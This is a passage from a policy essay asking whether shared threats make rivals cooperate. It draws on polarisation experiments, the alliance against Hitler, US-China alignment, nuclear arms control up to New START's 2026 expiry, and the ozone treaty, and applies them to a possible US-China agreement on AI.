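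For the first, she collected congressional speeches from 1873 onward about the 30 countries that had caused a security crisis for the United States, 71 crises in all. She then trained software to predict each speaker's party from the words alone. The software would be right half the time if Republicans and Democrats talked about a country in the same way, and more often if they talked about it differently. On average it was right about 73 percent of the time, and a crisis lowered that by about 1.2 percentage points at most. This small effect came largely from a handful of crises before 1940. In recent decades, crises have been associated with slightly more partisan speech.

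Her second study used 1,457 Gallup surveys from 1953 to 2012, with 1.8 million responses. It measured the gap between how the president's own party and the other party rated the president. The gap was 0.15 to 0.25 standard deviations narrower in surveys taken during a crisis (a standard deviation measures how much the gap usually varies). By the next survey, typically a week or two later, half of that effect had gone and the rest was too small to distinguish from chance. Crises that led to violence may have had longer effects. An approaching election widened the gap by two to four times as much as a crisis narrowed it, and polarisation in Congress explained more than either.

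The third study was an experiment in June 2019 with 2,500 American adults. One-fifth read nothing. The others read a short report, based on a real assessment by American intelligence agencies, about China's military growth, spying and ability to launch cyberattacks. Some were told the report came from nonpartisan experts, and others that it came from the Trump administration. Half of the readers also saw a warning about a coming ideological battle with China, because Myrick expected an attack on American values to be the threat most likely to make Americans feel like one nation.

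Participants rated both parties on a scale from 0 to 100. People who had read nothing rated their own party 53 points higher than the other. The reports reduced this difference by one to three points, which could easily be chance, and the warning about values did not help.

The reports changed views of China, but the effect depended heavily on their source. When they came from nonpartisan experts, the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' views of the Chinese threat was a third as large as among people who had read nothing. When they came from Trump, Republicans became more worried and Democrats did not, so the gap was twice as large as among people who had read nothing. The reports also made people more willing to use military force against China, and when they came from Trump, the gap between the parties on this question was about nine points wider than otherwise.

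In *Do External Threats Reduce Affective Polarization*, Kaiser and Seier (2023) found that reading about a foreign threat slightly reduced partisan division. They recruited 1,403 Americans online after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Some read an article about the invasion as a threat to American interests, some read about how Republicans and Democrats disagreed over President Biden's handling of it, and the rest read an unrelated article about raindrops on car windscreens. The article about the threat reduced the difference between people's ratings of the two parties by 2.9 points, from 51.4.

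Participants then played a game for real money. Two players earned something only if they agreed on an action, and one of them could raise the pair's total by accepting less. Reading about the invasion raised the probability of cooperating by about 6.5 percentage points, from 40.3 percent. The gain was just as large with a partner from the other party as with one from their own, so the threat seems to have made people more cooperative in general rather than specifically across party lines.

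A 2022 study by Eaman Jahani and colleagues found that a common enemy can increase partisan division. In the experiment, 1,670 Republicans and Democrats read about a common enemy (Iran and Russia), a patriotic event or something neutral, then did an online estimation task alongside a computer program labelled as a supporter of the other party. Reading about the common enemy made no significant difference to Democrats, but it made Republicans, especially strong conservatives, less willing to learn from the supposed Democrat. The experiment happened to be running during the crisis of January 2020, when Trump ordered the killing of the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. Republicans who took part after the crisis broke out were also less influenced by the supposed Democrat than those who took part before it.

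These results disagree less than they seem to. Myrick estimated changes of one to three points in feelings toward the other party, and Kaiser and Seier estimated 2.9. Myrick's margin of error was more than four points in either direction, so she could not have reliably detected an effect that small. Either way, the change is tiny beside a difference of more than 50 points.

The larger disagreement is about behaviour, and it comes partly from the different tasks the studies used. Jahani and colleagues measured whether people would trust an opponent's judgement, while Kaiser and Seier measured whether people would compromise with one to earn money together. Someone may gladly make a deal with an opponent whose opinions they despise. That is encouraging for rival governments, because they can reach an arms agreement without admiring each other.

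The threats also differed. In the spring of 2022, 80 percent of Democrats and 73 percent of Republicans supported strict sanctions on Russia, so the parties broadly agreed on who the enemy was. The 2020 crisis with Iran followed an order from a president whom Democrats opposed. This difference may also explain why Kaiser and Seier's article about party disagreement did no harm, whereas Trump's name on a report about China did. Kaiser and Seier's participants read that politicians disagreed about how to respond to a danger that nearly everyone recognised, while the Democrats in Myrick's study had a reason to doubt the danger itself. Unity may be compatible with disagreement about how to respond to a threat, but perhaps not with disagreement about whether the threat is real.

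All three experiments measured people's reactions shortly after they had read a few paragraphs, and none followed up with them weeks later, so they cannot show how long any effect lasts. Kaiser and Seier's paper was also a preliminary draft.

### What a rally gives leaders

Even a strong rally does not extend public unity to the rival state. Kaiser and Seier cite a study by Kai Gehring that found that Russia's 2014 attack on Ukraine made people in Eastern Europe identify more with the European Union and support its common policies. A common enemy can therefore strengthen cooperation among the countries it frightens, but these countries were already partners, and their unity was directed at Russia. Ukrainian opposition to giving up territory followed the same pattern as trust in Zelensky. The share of Ukrainians who told the Kyiv institute that their country should give up no territory under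 any circumstances fell from 82 percent in May 2022 to 51 percent in December 2024. A compromise with Russia would have been hardest for the public to accept when the country was most united.

A popular leader can use public support for either confrontation or peacemaking. Bush's high approval, and Democratic leaders' reluctance to challenge him on terrorism, accompanied an increasingly aggressive policy toward Iraq. But Gallup classes seven of its 16 large rallies as responses to hopes of peace. Johnson gained 14 points when he halted the bombing of North Vietnam in 1968, and Nixon gained 16 from the Vietnam peace agreement of 1973. One of the seven, the Truman Doctrine, is a doubtful example of peacemaking because it was a promise to help countries resist communism. The others suggest that voters will sometimes reward a leader for seeking peace with an enemy, though Brody's findings on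 summits make this far from certain.

A leader's gain in public support may not last long enough to matter. President Eisenhower's gain from the truce in Indochina lasted six weeks, and his gain from a summit in Geneva lasted five. After their first meeting, Reagan and Gorbachev took almost two years to reach an agreement in principle on missiles. A 19-week rally would have ended before a fifth of that time had passed. A leader who wanted to use public alarm about AI to reach an agreement with a rival would need to have most of the terms ready before the alarm began.

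## Rival powers facing a common enemy or nuclear war

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union united against Hitler in 1941, but their alliance broke up within two years of his defeat. The United States and China later aligned against the Soviet Union, and that alignment ended before the Soviet Union collapsed. Nuclear war is a different kind of common threat because the rivals made the weapons themselves. Their efforts to control this threat have lasted far longer, though most of the limits they agreed on are no longer in force.

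### The alliance against Hitler

In 1940 the Soviet Union had a non-aggression pact with Hitler and supplied him with grain and oil while he bombed Britain. Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941, and Winston Churchill, a lifelong enemy of communism, offered Stalin help that evening. Three weeks later Britain and the Soviet Union promised not to make a separate peace, and in May 1942 they signed an alliance that was to last 20 years. The United States sent the Soviet Union about $11 billion of supplies, including more than 400,000 trucks and jeeps.

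The physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell Stalin about the atomic bomb early, hoping to prevent an arms race, but in September 1944 they decided to keep it secret. Soviet spies had already reported on the project. The allies were therefore competing over the bomb while still fighting the same war, and having a common enemy did not slow that race.

Within days of Germany's surrender in May 1945, American officials cut off shipments to the Soviet Union, then resumed some because they wanted Stalin's help against Japan. Quarrels over Poland and Germany followed. In March 1947 President Truman promised to help countries resist communism, and in June 1948 Stalin blockaded West Berlin. Moscow did not annul its treaty with Britain until 1955, but the treaty had stopped affecting what either government did long before then.

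The United Nations survived, although the veto that each great power had insisted on often paralysed it. The Berlin Air Safety Centre, a more modest body, also survived. American, British, French and Soviet officers sat there in one building and cleared flights into the city, and they kept working through the blockade and every later crisis until 1990. None of the four powers wanted a mid-air collision, and none could gain much by cheating.

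Leaders still invoke the wartime alliance. When Xi Jinping, Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Xi recalled that their countries had been the main victors of the Second World War, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). A few days earlier, a Russian presidential aide had spoken of the wartime spirit of alliance.

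### Washington and Beijing against Moscow

American and Chinese soldiers fought each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953, and the two governments had no formal diplomatic relations until 1979. In March 1969 Chinese and Soviet troops clashed on their border. Mao came to see the Soviet Union as the greater danger, and President Nixon wanted a counterweight to Moscow and help in leaving Vietnam. Nixon visited China in February 1972, and the two sides issued a communiqué opposing "hegemony" in Asia, meaning Soviet domination. China sided with the stronger superpower against the nearer one, as Walt's balance-of-threat theory would predict.

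The United States and China never signed an alliance, but they cooperated extensively against the Soviet Union. American officials briefed the Chinese on Soviet troop deployments. After the United States lost its listening posts in Iran in the 1979 revolution, the two countries set up replacements in western China to track Soviet missile tests. In the 1980s the CIA bought Chinese weapons for Afghans fighting the Soviet army, and the United States sold military equipment to China.

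China began to move away from its alignment with the United States in 1982, after a dispute over American arms sales to Taiwan, and reopened talks with Moscow. Gorbachev's visit to Beijing in May 1989 ended the split between the two communist powers. A few weeks later the Chinese army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square, and Washington suspended military sales to China. The alignment had lasted about 17 years, and it weakened as China's fear of the Soviet Union faded.

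Diplomatic relations and trade between the United States and China outlived their alignment against the Soviet Union. Trade grew from less than $100 million in 1972 to about $20 billion in 1990 and more than $600 billion in 2018. The two governments renewed their 1979 agreement on scientific cooperation, in a narrower form, in December 2024. Companies and scientists had reasons to continue that did not depend on the Soviet threat. Taiwan remained as dangerous a dispute as before, because the 1972 communiqué had only set out each country's position.

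### Why distrustful allies fight well and part easily

Niou and Zeigler (2019), in *External Threat, Internal Rivalry, and Alliance Formation*, model two allies facing one outsider. Each of the three decides how much of its resources to spend on fighting, and the winners take whatever the losers have not spent. With some probability, the alliance collapses and all three fight one another.

The chance that the outsider loses is (1 + K)/3, where K = w + v(1 − w) and w is the outsider's share of all resources, so it rises with v. Allies that trust each other completely each leave some of the fighting to the other. An ally that expects betrayal arms itself heavily, because its weapons protect it from its partner as well as from the enemy.

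The model's formulas give these results for three equally strong sides. The last column is the outsider's chance of losing multiplied by the chance that the alliance holds.

| Chance that the alliance collapses | Share of the allies' resources spent on fighting | Chance that the outsider loses | Chance that it loses to a united alliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 44% | 44% |
| 25% | 38% | 50% | 38% |
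| 50% | 46% | 56% | 28% |

Distrust makes the outsider more likely to lose, but it also makes the allies less likely to win together. Niou and Zeigler add that allies can end up richer in a shaky alliance than in a secure one. In this example the gain is at most about 1 percent, and it disappears when the chance of collapse reaches one half. The weaker ally may also have to spend a larger share of its resources on fighting. If one ally has 46 percent of all resources, the other has 29 percent, and the alliance has an even chance of collapsing, the stronger ally spends 35 percent of its resources on fighting and the weaker about 45 percent.

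The model fixes the chance of collapse in advance, so it cannot represent the partnership of 1941 dissolving as victory approached. Niou and Zeigler suspect that the expectation of victory can break up an alliance, but they leave that for others to model. They do cite evidence from civil wars, where Zeigler found in 2016 that about three-quarters of rebel alliances united groups that had fought each other or held opposed ideologies, and that countries with such coalitions were more likely to return to war.

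Distrust between allies, an advantage in the wartime case, would be a disadvantage against AI. More Soviet tanks helped Britain because they were used against Germany. But two governments trying to avoid a loss of control need each other to hold back, and a government that expects betrayal will build more, as the nervous ally does in the model.

### What ends alliances

Brett Ashley Leeds, Andrew Long and Sara Mitchell found in 2000 that states had honoured about three-quarters of the alliance commitments tested by war between 1816 and 1944. That is better than cynics expect, though the governments had presumably chosen partners they found acceptable. Niou and Zeigler also cite a count of 135 militarised conflicts between allied states from 1816 to 2001.

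Leeds and Burcu Savun found in 2007 that governments were more likely to break two-member alliances early after a large shift in a member's power, a change in its political institutions or a new alliance with an outsider. They studied alliances formed between 1816 and 1989. James Morrow found in 1991 that alliances between unequal states last longer than those between equals. A strong state can trade protection for bases or influence, while two equals tend to want the same thing from each other. Kurt Gaubatz reported in 1996 that alliances between liberal democracies outlast other kinds.

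The United States and China are close to equals, only one of them is a democracy, and their relative power has changed quickly. An alliance between them would therefore be one of the more fragile kinds. But these studies cover promises of military support, whereas an AI agreement would restrict what the two sides do, so nuclear arms control is a closer comparison.

### NATO without the Soviet Union

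The United States, Canada and ten European countries founded NATO in 1949, and the alliance has outlasted the Soviet Union, the enemy it was formed to counter. Two years after the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, Kenneth Waltz predicted that NATO would not last many more years. Instead it grew from 16 members to 32 by 2024. It first went to war in the Balkans in the 1990s, and its members first invoked their mutual-defence clause after the attacks of September 11.

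In 2000, Celeste Wallander explained NATO's survival after the Cold War by the assets it had built. Some were useful only for stopping a Soviet invasion, but others, such as common headquarters, joint planning and settled procedures for consultation, could serve almost any military purpose. Members found it easier to adapt these than to start again, so they kept the organisation and changed its work.

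But institutions cannot be the whole explanation. The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet counterpart to NATO, also had a joint command, yet its members dissolved it in 1991 once Moscow could no longer force them to stay. Poland and its neighbours then joined NATO largely because they still feared Russia, so the old threat remained for some countries. The United States also kept paying for much of NATO's strength.

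NATO's survival is also weak evidence about rivals, because most of its members were already friends. Greece and Turkey were rivals, and membership did not stop them from backing opposite sides in Cyprus in 1974, when Turkey invaded the island. NATO set up a council with Russia, its former enemy, in 2002, but suspended practical cooperation in 2014 after Russia annexed Crimea. Still, Wallander's point suggests a way to make an AI agreement more durable. If its inspectors and laboratories also helped both countries against fraud or cyberattacks, the countries would have a reason to stay in the agreement when they worried less about losing control of AI.

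### The plan that failed in 1946

The atomic bomb frightened many of the people who had built it. The UN General Assembly's first resolution, in January 1946, set up a commission to find ways to eliminate atomic weapons. On 14 June the American delegate, the financier Bernard Baruch, told the commission it had to choose "between the quick and the dead".

Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would control the world's uranium and every dangerous stage of atomic production. It would send inspectors everywhere, and no great power could veto the punishment of a violator. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and give up those it had. Five days after the plan was presented, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that all countries first ban and destroy atomic weapons and then discuss controls. The commission approved the American plan on 30 December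 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but Soviet opposition then kept it from taking effect.

The American and Soviet governments both had reason to fear an atomic war, but each also feared the other's proposal. Baruch's plan would have opened the closed Soviet state to foreign inspectors and left only the Americans knowing how to build a bomb, under an international authority in which the United States had more allies. Gromyko's plan would have disarmed the United States before anyone could inspect Soviet activities. Neither country paused its weapons work in the meantime. The United States tested bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, during the talks, and the Soviet Union tested its first in August 1949.

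Under some conditions in Roussel and colleagues' model of an AI race, fear restrains only the leading state, while the state behind keeps racing. The situation in 1946 was worse, because the United States, then the leader, offered to stop only on terms that preserved its advantage. If the United States proposed freezing AI development while it was ahead, Beijing would suspect that this proposal, too, was meant to preserve an American advantage.

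### From the Cuban crisis to the first limits

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and for 13 days the two governments came close to war. Kennedy later put the odds of war between one in three and even. Messages between Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had taken hours to arrive, so in June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link, known as the hotline. It limited no weapons and cost almost nothing. Washington and Moscow still have a hotline, and the United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents in 2026.

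A ban on nuclear tests was harder to agree on, and the two sides had been discussing one since 1958. They disagreed over how many inspections of suspicious tremors a country should accept. By early 1963 the Americans wanted at least seven a year and Khrushchev would allow no more than three. The negotiators avoided the problem by leaving out underground tests. The treaty they signed on 5 August 1963 banned nuclear explosions in the air, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from outside, so no country had to admit inspectors. It ended most radioactive fallout, but the United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

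The non-proliferation treaty of 1968 was also easy for the superpowers to accept. It required other members not to acquire nuclear weapons and to admit inspectors, while the five states that already had the bomb kept theirs and promised only to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

The superpowers did not limit their own missiles until 1972, ten years after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1962 the United States had about eight times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union, which would not accept a freeze that made this gap permanent. By 1972 the Soviet Union had caught up in missiles, so both sides could accept limits. They could also check compliance with satellites that counted missile silos, and in the 1972 agreements they promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide what the satellites were meant to see.

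| Agreement | Main limit | How each side checked | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial test ban, 1963 | Tests in the air, in space and under water | Monitoring from outside | Still in force |
| Interim agreement (SALT I), 1972 | Numbers of long-range missile launchers | Satellites | Five-year term ended in 1977 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Defences against missiles | Satellites | United States withdrew in 2002 |
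| INF Treaty, 1987 | No ground-launched missiles with a range of 500–5,500 km | Inspectors until 2001, and satellites | United States withdrew in 2019 |
| START I, 1991 | 6,000 warheads and 1,600 missiles and bombers each | Inspectors, satellites and shared data | Expired in 2009 |
| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each | Up to 18 inspections a year, satellites and shared data | Expired in February 2026 |

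### What inspectors added

Satellites could count missile silos but could not show how many warheads a missile carried or how large an underground explosion had been. This made compliance hard to verify and helped delay the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1974 to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons. According to Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*, the treaty was still stalled in the US Senate under Reagan amid arguments over Soviet cheating. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured explosions at each other's test sites, and the Senate approved the treaty in 1990.

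The INF Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed in December 1987, went further. It eliminated 2,692 missiles, and for 13 years each side stationed inspectors at the gate of one of the other's missile factories. START I then moved the superpowers from capping to dismantling their strategic weapons, which are those with the range to strike the other side's homeland. It led to the removal of about 80 percent of those that existed at the time, according to Good Authority's *Good to Know* (2026).

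Arms control in these years also survived serious quarrels. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, the US Senate never ratified the second strategic arms agreement, SALT II, but both sides broadly kept to its limits until 1986. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* calls this compartmentalisation. Negotiators kept discussing nuclear weapons while their governments quarrelled over other issues, because they considered the weapons too dangerous to mix with those disputes.

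### How the limits came apart

Arms control began to unravel while relations were still fairly good. START II, which the United States and Russia signed in 1993, would have cut each side to about 3,000 warheads and banned missiles that carry more than one. Both countries ratified it, but according to Good Authority, Russia declared it void after the United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, when NATO's growth was also straining relations.

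In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile that the INF Treaty banned. Russia denied it, and the factory inspections that might have settled some doubts had ended in 2001. The United States withdrew in August 2019. American officials also complained that the treaty restricted the United States while China, which had never signed it, built hundreds of missiles of the kind it banned.

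That left New START, whose inspections stopped in March 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed. In early 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation, demanding that Washington first end its support for Ukraine, and both sides stopped exchanging data. For decades negotiators had kept arms control separate from other disputes, but Russia was now using it as leverage in one. China did much the same in 2024, when it suspended nuclear talks over American arms sales to Taiwan. Its foreign ministry said Washington had to respect China's "core interests" first.

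Yet Russia did not rush to build up its arsenal after inspections and data exchanges ended. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the US State Department judged in 2024 that Russia was probably close to the limit on deployed warheads for much of the year and might have exceeded it slightly for a time. Both countries had planned their new missiles and bombers on the assumption that the limits would hold. For three years, habit and long-term budgets, with some help from satellites, partly replaced inspections.

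In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's main limits for a year after the treaty expired, without verification. Trump said it sounded like a good idea but let the treaty lapse on 5 February 2026 and called for a better one. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. A week after the expiry, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said his country would respect the old limits as long as the United States did (Arms Control Association, *The End of New START and What's Next?*, 2026). Without inspectors to correct mistakes, such a promise depends entirely on each side's view of the other.

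### What limits remain

For the first time since 1972, no treaty caps American or Russian strategic weapons. If both countries loaded as many warheads as their missiles and bombers can carry, their arsenals could nearly double. The Federation of American Scientists thinks this is highly unlikely, since a full load would leave submarine crews with fewer choices of target, but it expects some increases over the next few years. The United States could load its bombers fastest, within days or weeks, because it keeps hundreds of nuclear bombs and cruise missiles at their bases.

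The partial test ban and the non-proliferation treaty remain in force. The wider Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. It has 188 signatures and a working network of monitoring stations, and the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) says that no state is openly violating it. But it has never formally taken effect, because nine countries that must ratify it, including the United States, have not done so.

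The United States now accuses China of a secret nuclear test in June 2020, with a force of about ten tons of TNT. The monitoring network recorded two tiny tremors on the day of the alleged test, 12 seconds apart, but it can reliably identify only explosions of about 500 tons or more. On-site inspections could investigate a case like this, but no country can demand one until the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty takes effect. The US mission to the UN called the treaty "unverifiable" when it announced an event on testing in October 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). Trump has threatened to resume American testing, which stopped in 1992.

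The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France have held a low-level dialogue since 2010 without producing any limits. In Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump, Xi and Putin repeated the statement on nuclear war that Reagan and Gorbachev made in Geneva in 1985. They also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but gave no timetable, and Putin said nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, mocks the leaders for recycling a 41-year-old vow. The five powers in the low-level dialogue had also repeated it in January 2022, weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine.

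The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) says that no arms control negotiations are under way with Russia or China. The association campaigns for such talks and openly criticizes Trump, but the Reuters account in The Korea Times agrees that none were announced at the summit.

Unequal forces are again one obstacle to arms limits. China has long refused to negotiate until the United States and Russia make deep cuts, much as the Soviet Union once refused a freeze that would have left it behind. Trump said before the summit that the Chinese had asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons if they stopped building. In Shenzhen, Xi did not repeat the demand for deep cuts. China expects to have more than 1,000 deployed strategic weapons by 2030. If the history of the 1960s is a guide, serious limits may have to wait until China has built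 enough to feel equal.

### Fear, inspection and cheap promises

Supporters of arms control often say that the Cuban missile crisis frightened the leaders into negotiating, and that inspection kept the agreements going after the fear had passed. The test ban supports the first claim, because the two sides settled within ten months of the crisis after more than four years of deadlock, although the technical problem had not changed. The threshold treaty supports the second, because the Senate accepted it only after the joint measurements.

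Over a longer period, fear is a poor guide to when rivals cooperate. In 1946 it was widespread, but the talks failed. The deepest cuts came with START I in 1991, when the Cold War was ending and war looked less likely than it had for decades. When New START expired in 2026, the UN was warning that the risk of nuclear use was at its highest in decades, according to *New START* (Sobhan, 2026). The rivalry was in decline in 1991, but not in 1946 or 2026.

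A more sceptical view is that governments sign only agreements that require little of them. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that high compliance with treaties proves less than it seems, because most treaties ask states to do roughly what they would have done anyway. Much of the nuclear record fits this view. The 1963 test ban still allowed underground tests. The non-proliferation treaty mainly restrained countries other than the two superpowers. The 1972 freeze limited launchers but not warheads, so both sides put several warheads on each missile and their arsenals kept growing. Russia's behaviour after 2023 also fits if it stayed near the New START limits because it had never planned to exceed them.

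But the sceptics cannot easily explain the INF Treaty, under which the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. A government that wanted only a symbolic gesture would not have accepted such unequal cuts, or American inspectors at a factory gate in the Urals. These concessions were real, though they may have seemed smaller to Gorbachev than they would have to Brezhnev, because Gorbachev was in a weak position and wanted better relations to help his economy. Both superpowers also gave up nationwide missile defences for 30 years, though neither was sure it could have built good ones.

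The sceptics' argument also applies to how long agreements last. The hotline, the partial test ban and the non-proliferation treaty required the smallest sacrifices from the superpowers, and all three have lasted more than 55 years. None of the treaties that made them destroy weapons or forgo ones they wanted has survived. Those treaties needed roughly equal forces and reliable checks, and they fared best when relations were improving. Modest AI agreements, such as a channel for reporting accidents, could therefore last a long time even between hostile governments. A halt to the most advanced AI would require a large sacrifice, and two governments that each believe AI will decide their rivalry would find it harder to accept than a cut in missiles they already had in excess.

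## The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol required its members to give up a family of useful chemicals found in refrigerators, spray cans, insulating foam and microchip factories. It is still in force, unlike the nuclear treaties that made the superpowers give up weapons. Every country has joined, and the members have tightened it repeatedly. The first governments signed it on 16 September 1987, five days before Reagan's speech to the United Nations about an alien threat.

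### Signed on a theory

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are cheap and stable, do not burn, and are not poisonous. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, worked out that CFCs do not break down in the lower atmosphere. They drift up into the stratosphere, where radiation splits them and releases chlorine. Other scientists had proposed a year earlier that chlorine at that height would set off a chain reaction that destroys ozone, the gas that shields the ground from the ultraviolet rays that cause skin cancer.

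The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and a few other countries did the same. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and "appropriate measures" but set no limits. The United States had wanted other countries to ban spray cans too, while the European Community preferred the cap on production capacity it had already adopted, so each side was proposing the rule that would cost it least.

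Two months later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station was about 40 percent lower than in the 1960s. Satellites had missed the drop because their software set aside readings that low as probable errors. Chlorine over Antarctica had tripled without any visible effect, then crossed a threshold that nobody had predicted.

According to the chief American negotiator, fear of this "ozone hole" did not drive governments to a treaty. Benedick (2005), in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, told the US Senate that most scientists considered the hole an anomaly during the talks, because it did not fit their models and might have had natural causes. Thirty years of measurements had shown no significant loss of ozone over the latitudes where most people live, and the models predicted no global loss for at least 20 years if emissions stayed level.

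The talks began in late 1986. The European Community, Japan and the Soviet Union opposed strong controls. The Americans came across an official European negotiating instruction drafted on the letterhead of Atochem, a French CFC manufacturer. Some of Reagan's officials tried to reverse the American position, arguing that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses. Reagan overruled them. The treaty of September 1987 committed rich countries to halving their CFC use by 1999.

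About two weeks after the signing, an expedition to Antarctica announced that it had found high levels of chlorine and the worst seasonal ozone loss yet. In March 1988 an international panel confirmed that CFCs caused the hole and that ozone had also thinned over North America, Europe, the Soviet Union, China and Japan.

### How much fear explains

Fear was present in the 1987 talks. The political scientist Karen Litfin argued in 1994 that the ozone hole shaped them even though the negotiators had agreed not to consider it. But fear cannot explain why some governments wanted controls and others resisted them. Britain had the most direct warning, since its own scientists had found the hole, yet it was among the most reluctant. According to Benedick, it even stopped paying for the Antarctic mission that made the discovery, and American chemical companies, which wanted the question settled either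 way, replaced the funding.

After March 1988, the effect of fear is easier to see. Within days, the American company DuPont, the world's largest CFC maker, announced that it would stop making them. In 1990 governments agreed to end CFC production, and in 1992 they brought the date forward. But by then the chemical companies were developing substitutes, so both alarm and profit favored ending production. The case fits the claim that a common threat promotes cooperation, but only once other conditions had made cooperation cheap.

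### Why acting looked worthwhile

The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 that controls would cost the United States about $21 billion. If every country kept to the treaty, the benefits to Americans would be worth about $3,575 billion, mostly from avoided skin-cancer deaths over more than a century. If the United States cut its CFCs and nobody else did, the benefits would still be worth about $1,363 billion, or 65 times the cost.

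The exact numbers depend on how economists value lives saved far in the future, but the estimate would have to be wrong by a huge margin to change the conclusion. By its own estimate, the United States did better to give up CFCs whatever other countries did, so it was not in a prisoner's dilemma. Neither state reaches that position in the theory section's worked example. The United States still had good reason to want a treaty, which would more than double the benefits and keep foreign competitors from selling what American companies no longer could.

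American industry reached a similar view. In September 1986 an alliance of about 500 companies that made or used CFCs accepted the idea of international controls. They faced pressure for regulation at home and preferred rules that would also bind their rivals.

Substitutes made the choice easier. Barrett notes in Policy Exchange's *Negotiating the next climate change treaty* (2009) that the companies best placed to invent replacements were the ones already making CFCs. The treaty therefore gave the firms losing the CFC market a new one. Benedick adds that existing technology could not meet the first targets, but that the certainty of a shrinking CFC market set off a race for alternatives. Four months after the signing, several hundred industry representatives attended a trade fair for substitutes in Washington. AT&T began cleaning circuit boards with a product made from citrus fruit.

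### Trade limits, delays and a fund

A government that stayed out could still have hoped to profit. Ozone-destroying chemicals do the same damage wherever anyone releases them, as the OECD points out, so a factory that moved from a member country to an outsider would have undone the member's cuts. Barrett calls this leakage.

The treaty addressed this by banning trade between members and non-members in the controlled chemicals and in products containing them. Members never had to impose the ban to force a country to join. Barrett argues that everyone believed they would impose it, because members feared leakage and the ban would have protected them. Many threats in international politics fail because carrying them out would hurt the country that made them. Here, as more countries joined, the market left outside shrank. Duncan Brack's 1996 study also found that the trade rules had contributed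 significantly to attracting members, according to its publisher, Routledge.

The trade ban alone would have been hard on poorer countries, which had done little to cause the problem. An Indian diplomat told Benedick, "Rich man's problem – rich man's solution." The treaty let developing countries that used few CFCs delay their cuts by ten years. In 1990, governments added a fund through which rich countries pay the extra cost of switching to substitutes. They promised $240 million for the first three years, but $80 million of that depended on China and India joining.

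China joined in 1991. India had planned to expand its CFC industry but joined in 1992, after its potential export market shrank and the fund offered to help, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. The Foreign Service Journal (2010) describes the fund and the longer deadlines as essential to winning over both countries. The trade ban would have looked like bullying without the payments, but it also made it harder for poor countries to hold out for more money.

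In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) argues that a treaty must enforce both participation and compliance, because punishing members for cheating achieves little if they can leave. The ozone treaty did this mainly by making it unattractive to be outside it.

The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that many countries had cut CFCs by more than the treaty required before it took effect, so it may largely have recorded what governments would have done anyway. This is a serious challenge to the idea that the original 50 percent target made a difference, and the American cost estimates support it. The argument is much less convincing for later years, when members ended CFC production and countries such as India changed their plans after the treaty offered them money and threatened their trade.

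### Rules that tighten themselves

The ozone treaty's limits are permanent, so they continue to apply to a government that loses interest unless it acts to escape them. Arms control treaties often expire, and governments then have to agree again at a time when they may no longer be frightened. Barrett contrasts permanent limits with the five-year targets of the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which gave companies little reason to invest in new technology.

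The treaty also set up panels of scientists and industry experts to review the evidence regularly. Barrett thinks the technology panel matters because many of its members work in the industries concerned and know which uses of a chemical they can replace. Governments follow its advice when they set new targets, so the companies affected have usually already accepted that they can meet those targets. If consensus fails, a two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on chemicals already covered, and the change binds every member without further ratification.

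| Decision | Rich countries | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Halve CFCs by 1999 | Ten-year delay |
| London, 1990 | End CFCs by 2000 | End CFCs by 2010 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | End CFCs by 1996 | End CFCs by 2010 |
| Kigali, 2016 | Cut HFCs by 85% by 2036 | Cut HFCs by 80% by 2045 or 85% by 2047 |

Benedick reported that the list of controlled chemicals had grown from eight to more than 90 by 2005. The negotiators set limits on particular chemicals and lowered them as substitutes became available. This let them avoid the problem that ruined cooperation in Barrett and Dannenberg's games, because they did not need to agree on where the threshold for disaster lay.

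### Four decades of results

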